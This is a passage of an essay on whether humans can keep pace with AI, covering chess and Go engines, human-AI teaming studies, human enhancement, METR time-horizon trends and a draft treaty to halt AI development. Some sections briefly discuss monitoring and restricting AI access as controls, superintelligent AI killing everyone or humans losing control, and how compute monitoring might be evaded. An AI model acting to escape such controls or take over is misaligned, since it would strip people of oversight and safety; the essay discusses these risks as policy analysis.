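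That figure is rough, because programs are rated on games against other programs and people on games against other people. A program's rating also depends on the format. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one kind of chess with shuffled starting positions and at 4093 in another.

Handicap games compare people and programs directly. Hikaru Nakamura, now joint second in the world, played matches against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela started without a knight, and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. These were blitz games, with only a few minutes per player, so Nakamura might have done better with more time. But even a big head start is hard to keep against Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela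 Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes players who began a rook ahead and still lost, some with accuracy scores of 90 to 92 per cent.

In March 2026 the Leela project offered a prize to the first titled player to win ten blitz games, with more wins than losses, against a version playing without its two knights. The organiser thought it would probably take one of the world's top grandmasters to claim the prize (Leela Chess Zero, 2026).

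### Teams of people and computers

For some years after computers began beating the best players, a person and a computer together could still play better than the computer alone. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

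In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Some of their opponents were grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which moves to examine and which program to trust.

The advantage of such teams faded during the 2010s, though no single event marks its end. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly every game is now a draw, so a player's own judgement rarely decides the result. The draws don't rule out a small human contribution, since very good play on both sides tends to produce a draw anyway. But someone about 1,000 rating points weaker than a program will usually be wrong to overrule it.

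### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn from a program's moves even if they can't improve them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not already have.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers. The list in the layer the researchers mostly used has 16,384 entries. They looked for a pattern in these numbers, a vector, that was stronger along the moves AlphaZero preferred than along those it rejected. Of the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, so that it would capture one idea and leave out irrelevant detail.

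They then tested whether the idea was new by rebuilding v from the patterns found in human games and from those found in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a vector only if this number stayed positive no matter how many patterns they used to rebuild it. They also dropped ideas they could not teach to another AI from examples.

Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, then solved chess puzzles based on the remaining ideas. Next they studied AlphaZero's answers and calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

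| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, planning to pull the bishop back afterwards. The pawn's new position weakened the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster given this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to the square AlphaZero planned to retreat it to. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that idea before studying AlphaZero's answers, and two out of four afterwards.

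This evidence is encouraging but thin. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, and the second set may have been easier. There was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

### Go after AlphaGo

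In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Other superhuman programs followed by the end of 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, it used KataGo, a strong Go program, to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's preferred move.

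The quality of human moves had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. The researchers measured this by finding the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records.

Before the superhuman programs, new moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the study's quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they scored only about 0.09 points lower. Familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so professionals had become much better at departing from tradition.

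Shin and colleagues checked whether players had improved merely by memorising the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games had reached a new position by move 21. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would no longer have helped.

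The study has no comparison group of professionals without AI, so it cannot show how they would have played without it. KataGo may also overrate moves that resemble its own style. But a sudden improvement after decades of little change is hard to explain without the new programs, which let players check any move.

### Why better play did not close the gap

A program can show a person a good idea, but the person cannot copy everything that helped the program find it. On the best hardware, Stockfish can examine over 500 million positions a second. It also beats every human on old or cheap computers, so speed is not its only advantage. Its developers train its neural network on hundreds of billions of positions, far more than anyone could study in a lifetime.

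Each new version of a chess engine also builds on earlier ones, whereas every young chess player has to start from the beginning. Stockfish 18 was up to 46 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 19 was up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18. Human players would have had to improve by as much to keep the gap from widening.

Ratings cannot show whether chess players have improved, because they depend on results against other people. If everyone learns from the same programs, everyone can play better while the average rating stays the same. Carlsen's rating is his lowest since November 2010, but that doesn't show that he is playing worse. Shin and colleagues could detect the improvement in Go because they compared players with a fixed program instead of with each other.

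Humans are still far behind the best chess programs, even though chess should be a fairly easy game to catch up in. Its rules never change, and the programs can't improve beyond perfect play. In science or engineering, the leader may not reach a limit for a long time.

### The Jacobian conjecture

Mathematics has no comparable rating, but a result from July 2026 shows what people can learn from a machine's discovery. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole.

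On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the AI system Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it by computer the same day. With u = 1 + xy, the three outputs of the map are

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A map can be reversed near any point where a number called its Jacobian determinant is not zero. This map's determinant is −2 everywhere, so it can be reversed near every point. But (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both lead to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no one can tell from the output alone which point it came from. Anyone who knows school algebra can check this by substitution.

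Finding the map was harder. The mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation the next day on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He pointed out that in a map of this size, roughly 1,300 terms of the determinant all have to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would therefore be very unlikely to succeed.

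Tao rebuilt the example from a much simpler operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) could have come from three different pairs, since the linear polynomial could be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. The multiplication therefore cannot be reversed as a whole.

The multiplication can still be reversed locally. Suppose the linear factor is t − 1 and the quadratic factor has roots 2 and 3. If the product changes very slightly, its roots will stay close to 1, 2 and 3, and the root near 1 must still belong to the linear factor. This works as long as the two factors share no root, which Tao guaranteed by fixing a quantity called the resultant at 1.

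So far the map had four dimensions, and its starting points did not form the ordinary kind of space the conjecture is about. Tao therefore took a three-dimensional slice. Most slices would also have the wrong shape, but one type is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao could prove this by calculation, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Similarly, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen could explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not why they have the coefficients they do.

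Tao gave other mathematicians most of an explanation of the counterexample within a day, after using an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and check some calculations. Fortune (2026) was therefore too pessimistic about this result when it described AI as reaching places in mathematics where the human mind cannot follow. But understanding one counterexample does not enable a mathematician to find the next. Tao's explanation does not settle the two-dimensional case of the conjecture, which is still open.

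Japan's early cotton industry had a similar difficulty, because a translated book on spinning could not replace engineers with experience in the mills. Tao's post offers more than a list of steps, because it suggests what kind of construction to look for. A sign that mathematicians had developed their own ability to find such constructions would be a series of comparable discoveries that they made without AI, or that depended on their own ideas about where AI should search.

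### The view of AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would object that mathematicians have no reason to work without AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to treat AI as something like a separate species that humans have to compete with.

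In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors ten thousand years ago, but they can fly and cure infections. On this view AI raises human capability, and comparing an unaided mathematician with AI makes no more sense than comparing a runner with a car. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an extremely capable AI could have little power if people audited it, monitored it and gave it only the access each task required.

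They expect people to have time to set up such controls because useful inventions spread slowly. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a technology from turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. A model's good test results may be weak evidence that a product built on it is useful.

The history of the unequal treaties strongly supports this view. The Japanese did not need to become more intelligent to catch up, and China lost in 1895 mainly because its institutions were weak. If tools and institutions decided those contests, humans who control AI might have little to fear from its intelligence.

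But the tools in all those cases needed people to operate them. Japan's battleships were useless without trained crews, so better ships made Japanese sailors more powerful. AI can increasingly operate other tools by itself. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people turned to mental work when machines replaced muscle power, and asks what they will do once machines do that too. *AI is not normal technology*, on the website LessWrong, expects some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion to prove wrong.

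### What people add when they work with AI

Experiments can test part of this disagreement by comparing people who have AI with people alone and with AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with a statistic called Hedges' g:

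g = (team's average score − comparison score) / standard deviation

A g of 0.5 means that the team did better by half a standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores.

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

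Judging by the first row, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI helps people do better. But where the AI was better than people, it usually did better alone than with them. In one experiment, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. In another with the same design, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent.

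Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so someone who misjudged the AI could overrule good advice. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, those teams did slightly better than people or AI alone, but the difference could have been due to chance. Human-AI teams did better at creating things such as text and images than at choosing between fixed options.

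Professionals make similar mistakes. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, but radiologists with access to it did about as well on average as those without. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes an experiment in which fact-checkers could see an AI's estimate of whether a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than if they had accepted its answer.

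The systems in Vaccaro's experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, so the results are an outdated guide to which tasks people do better than AI. The pattern may still hold, and if it does, people will improve on AI's work in fewer tasks as AI gets better.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a more hopeful explanation. It re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Most participants therefore had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable.

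When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the average g for humans and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31. The first estimate is uncertain (plausible range −0.18 to 0.48), and no experiment compared groups that differed only in whether they received feedback. But the result fits what happened in Go, where professionals could test their ideas against a program as often as they liked.

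Learning to work with AI can also just mean learning to agree with it. In the three studies with detailed enough records, Berger and colleagues found that participants moved towards the AI's answers when the AI was better than they were and they had enough information to tell. This brings a team's score closer to the AI's without giving the person anything to add. Feedback also requires a way to know the right answer. A Go program can evaluate a move immediately, and a mathematician can check a counterexample by substitution, but a government that takes AI advice on a long-term policy might wait decades to find out whether the advice was good.

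Jobs involve more than the single tasks in these experiments. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Hinton has since withdrawn that claim. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for decisions, so a program that reads scans well replaces only part of their work. A superintelligent AI would do almost all the thinking involved better than people, so radiologists might keep their jobs mainly because patients or the law required a human.

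## Human enhancement and the time it would need

Go professionals improved by studying superhuman programs but never matched them. A more radical response is human enhancement, which means raising people's mental ability by biological or technical means, such as embryo selection or brain implants. Unlike the reforms in Japan and Siam, which changed schools, courts and armies, enhancement would change the people themselves. The proposals differ greatly in how much ability they might add, but most would take decades, while AI companies now release stronger models every few months.

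### Choosing embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each. Geneticists combine thousands of small genetic differences into a score that predicts a trait such as height or intelligence. If the couple picks the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the child's IQ should rise on average by

expected gain = (expected maximum of n draws) × 15 × √(v/2)

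where n is the number of embryos, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts. The expected maximum is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The formula halves v because embryos from the same parents share so much DNA that their scores have only half the variance found in the whole population.

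For ten embryos the expected maximum is 1.54. If v is 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about five points.

| Embryos | v = 0.05 | v = 0.10 | v = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

The right-hand column matches the estimates in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which considered what parents could do with much better genetic data. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from the polygenic scores available at the time. The two papers differ mainly in the value of v. Using more embryos helps little, since going from ten to a hundred adds only about three points when v is 0.10.

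Companies have made larger claims. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that Heliospect Genomics was promising an average gain of more than six IQ points to customers who chose among ten embryos. By the formula, a six-point gain requires a v of about 0.135. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began openly selling embryo scores that covered intelligence.

Critics object that a score can overstate how much it would help a couple choose between their own embryos, because some of its predictive power comes from differences between families, such as parents' education. Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants, most of whom were European. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering this screening to patients.

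Even a real gain of five points would be hard for a family to notice. Siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, so two siblings differ by 12 points on average. A child chosen from ten embryos with v at 0.10 would still have roughly a one-in-three chance of scoring lower than a randomly chosen sibling. Similarly, Karavani and colleagues found that in most of the large families they examined, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

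The effect would be greater on the number of very able people. If everyone in a generation gained five points, the share with an IQ above 145 would almost triple, from 0.13 to 0.38 per cent. But most parents do not use IVF, so the real change would be far smaller.

### Editing genes, and waiting for the child

Selection can only choose among the genetic combinations two parents produce. Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA so that its descendants inherit the change, could in principle go further. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first edited babies in 2018, after altering a single gene in the hope of protecting them from HIV.

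Intelligence is a much harder target because each genetic difference has a tiny effect. Suppose each edit added 0.2 IQ points, so that a gain of ten points needed 50 edits. If each edit carried a 1 per cent risk of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, but because the risk accumulates with each edit, editing would have to become very accurate before anyone could responsibly use it this way. Researchers would also have to know which genetic differences cause higher intelligence and which merely occur alongside it.

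Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeating selection in a laboratory, by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the chosen embryos. They thought five rounds might add as many as 65 points, and ten rounds as many as 130. Each round would be much shorter than a human generation, but the final embryo would still have to grow into an adult.

A child conceived in January 2027 would turn 20 in late 2047 and would need several more years of training before contributing to research. Engineers cannot shorten this wait by working faster. Treating adults would avoid it, but Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI and the long-term future, doubts that this would work well. In *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), he points out that much of the variation in mental ability arises during early brain development. He concludes that genetic engineering matters only if advanced AI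 is decades away.

### What brain implants have done

Adults could use a brain–computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Most of the progress has been in helping people with paralysis. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface that turned a paralysed woman's attempts at speech into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. The interface in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) was over 97 per cent accurate for a man with motor neurone disease. He used it to hold conversations at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 160 in ordinary speech.

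Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024, and two years later it had 21 people in its trials. The first, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a computer cursor at 8 bits a second. Engineers measure this by having a user click on one target after another in a grid:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / seconds

where N is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so 8 bits a second means roughly five correct clicks every six seconds. Neuralink's own engineers managed about 10 bits a second with an ordinary mouse.

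This was a great improvement for Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders. A healthy person would have gained nothing, since a computer mouse was faster. The trials tested whether an implant could restore lost abilities, and they provide no evidence that an implant can improve anyone's thinking or learning.

### The case for merging with AI

Musk argues that the connection between people and computers is too slow, and that a faster one would let humans form a kind of symbiosis with AI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects tiny machines in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that a merger was probably the best case for humanity, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which raised about $250 million and in January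 2026 announced plans to reach neurons using molecules and ultrasound. The company presented a research programme but no results from patients.

One attraction of merging with AI is that people would not need to catch up if every improvement in the AI also improved them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, answer no to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. Someone might eventually build one as fast as a racing car, but cars would reach that speed long before.

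Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people need a faster connection. Screens already deliver words to the brain in a form it can absorb. To improve on reading, an implant would have to fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and neuroscientists do not know how the brain stores these. They add that partly working this out might help AI researchers before it helped anyone with an implant.

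Shulman agrees that communication is not the main bottleneck, and thinks the speed of human thought is. *The unbearable slowness of being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) provides some support. It estimates that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, even though their senses take in around a billion. If that is right, Arbaugh's implant already transmitted at close to the rate at which anyone can make decisions.

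Merging a brain with an AI also has the same problem as teaming people with chess programs. Shulman expects enhancement to let people keep up with human-level AI for a few weeks or months at most. The AI half would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, until the combination was in effect an AI system. The person might still feel involved but would contribute very little.

All three writers see some value in enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to pursue it because smarter people might find a way out of the danger. Shulman thinks its value would lie in better early decisions, such as how to make the first human-level AI systems safe. These decisions need people who are good enough at the right moment, which is a lower standard than matching superintelligent AI indefinitely. Having more exceptionally able people could matter most for these decisions.

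Enhanced people would have to be ready before the decisions were made, and Shulman did not expect the available methods to achieve much by then. He also warned against giving an untrusted AI the power to read from and write to human brains. He saw more promise in a political use of implants. If they could detect lies, American and Chinese leaders might be able to prove to each other that they meant to keep a treaty on AI.

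### Whether an emulated person would count

Brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software. In October 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience.

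Shulman thinks emulation could eventually go further than any other enhancement, because people could copy an emulated mind, speed it up and gradually improve it. Like Yudkowsky and Soares with implants, he sees a danger that researchers who understood parts of the brain well could use that knowledge to build AI before they could emulate any particular person. He therefore sees emulation mainly as something to attempt with the help of early advanced AI, which would already have to be trustworthy.

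An emulated person who kept their memories and attachments would have a fair claim to be human, but the rest of humanity might not have caught up. If a thousand fast copies of one person ran the world's research, everyone else would still depend on a much stronger party, though one that remembered being like them. When Japan recovered its courts, Japanese judges gained authority over everyone in the country. For humanity to achieve something comparable, the emulations would have to answer to ordinary people, or ordinary people would need a way to become emulations too.

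### Putting AI into the catch-up formula

The nonprofit METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how quickly time horizons have risen. In January, Cotra expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. The record was then about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12. According to a passage reposted by 53AI, METR measured the next big step, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

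METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in METR's plot as four months.

Doubling every four months is a growth rate of about 2.08 a year in the catch-up formula, which divides the logarithm of the gap by the follower's growth rate minus the leader's. Suppose AI can already handle tasks twice as long as people can, and enhancement doubles the length people can handle every 25 years. That would be a remarkable achievement, but it gives humans a growth rate of only 0.028:

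time = ln(2) / (0.028 − 2.08) ≈ −0.34 years

The negative answer means that the two sides were level about four months ago and that the gap is growing. The exact rates hardly matter, because the gap would still grow if AI improved at a twentieth of its measured speed. Its horizon would then double every six or seven years, while the human horizon would double every 25 years.

The leader's growth rate may also be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for slower progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the field had been moving extremely fast since about the summer.

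One reason could be that AI now helps to build AI. Newsroom America reports METR's finding that this help might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way. If the finding is right, a formula that assumes steady growth rates makes catching up look easier than it is.

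### Where the comparison breaks down

Equal proportional increases in an AI system's time horizon can reflect different gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth may have been less impressive than it looks on the curve.

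The figures for individual models are also uncertain. Cotra gives a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in estimating how long tasks take people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis. The doubling time matters more for catching up, because the formula depends more on growth rates than on the present gap. But METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well.

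Tests also favour tasks with clear answers. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. An estimate based on the trend put the length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time at 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

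This huge difference suggests that benchmark results are a poor guide to how much office work AI can do unaided. It is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because the companies have published such figures for only a few months. Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead on this kind of work.

No formula can convert IQ points into hours of task length. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no proper scale, because nobody has a unit that represents the same amount of improvement wherever it occurs. On this view, neither "twice as capable" nor the doubling every 25 years that I assumed has a definite meaning.

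The timing of human enhancement and AI progress can be compared without a common scale. A child from a selected embryo needs at least twenty years to become a researcher. If AI's horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double 60 times in that period, growing by a factor of about a billion billion. That extrapolation isn't credible, but for enhanced children to arrive in time, AI progress would have to stop almost completely, or superintelligence would have to be much further away than it appears.

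People who favour enhancement have noticed this problem. The 2023 LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade*, to which Shulman was replying, guessed that enhancement would take about 15 years and that humans would lose control of AI in about six. One commenter thought even 30 years would be fast. Another had begun a doctorate in neuroscience to work on enhancement, but came to think it was 50 to 75 years away and switched to AI safety. He argued that gaining extra time would be easier than speeding up the biology.

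### A treaty to halt AI

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to provide that time by stopping the development of more powerful AI. Their book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The drafters offer it as an illustration and say that they are not experts in international law and that their numerical limits are guesses.

Under the draft, countries would promise not to build superintelligent AI and to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from building it. A new International Superintelligence Agency would check that they complied. Its executive council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Every member would have one vote, so those five would have no veto.

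The main limits concern the arithmetic a computer performs while training an AI, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The country reports the run beforehand, with its code, and the agency can refuse or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless two-thirds of the council approves an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

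The agency would also control the hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a registered building open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to find and move these chips. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory, and countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy any.

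The drafters chose 16 chips because 16 H100s, which perform at most 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, would need two years of continuous work at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. Real training runs well below full speed and would take longer. The limit on further training is easier to evade, because the same 16 chips could start from a model that someone had already released and reach 10²³ in 73 days at full speed.

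Governments would also ban research that made AI more capable or cheaper to train, including work on better chip designs. If a country suspected another of cheating, a majority of the council could order an inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. As a last resort, the treaty would permit sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on computing centres, including in countries that had never signed.

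### The state capacity it would demand

Such a treaty would need a great deal of state capacity. In 1858 the shogun's government signed treaties that it could not make Satsuma obey. A modern government that could not find the computers in its own provinces would have the same problem and would have to solve it within four months.

Research is harder to monitor than chips, because it can happen on a whiteboard, while chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power. Under the draft, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields and penalise banned work. International officials could interview former AI researchers, monitor where they lived and worked, and place auditors inside some organisations. Even a capable democracy might find this hard to reconcile with its laws on privacy and free speech.

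The number of people to watch might be manageable. The annotations cite David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, who guessed in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. But if training becomes cheaper and AI can do more of the research, many more people will be able to make progress.

The drafters' best precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The drafters regard a single superintelligent AI as comparable to a full nuclear war, so four exceptions would be far too many by their standard.

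Countries that did not join would also face limits they had never accepted, and could be attacked for ignoring them. This uncomfortably resembles the nineteenth-century treaties, although the stated purpose is to prevent a shared disaster and members would accept the same limits.

### Whether a halt could last long enough

Amodei wants to slow AI development but opposes stopping it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely.

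Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause immediately and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei and Lifland agree that a country acting alone has only as much time for safety work as its lead allows. They differ mainly over how long that work will take.

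Milder measures would gain much less time than enhancement needs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies limit the share of their computing power they use to make AI more capable, and that auditors check this. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. A year would be useful for negotiating a treaty, but a child from an embryo selected at the start of that year would be only about three months old at the end of it.

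A treaty that lasted twenty years would face another difficulty. It became clearer in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's records of how its models had improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that companies pause whenever their models reach an agreed score at predicting text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that this score ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

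Kaplan's account of computing power bears more directly on the treaty. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with much less, including models that were the best of their time. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run. California and New York use the same figure to decide which models their AI safety laws cover.

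backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring computers. Some plans assume that governments can let better algorithms spread, because they will be watching every computer large enough to use them. If the computer can be smaller, secret projects become easier and the pause cannot last as long. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covered most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest might have needed more.

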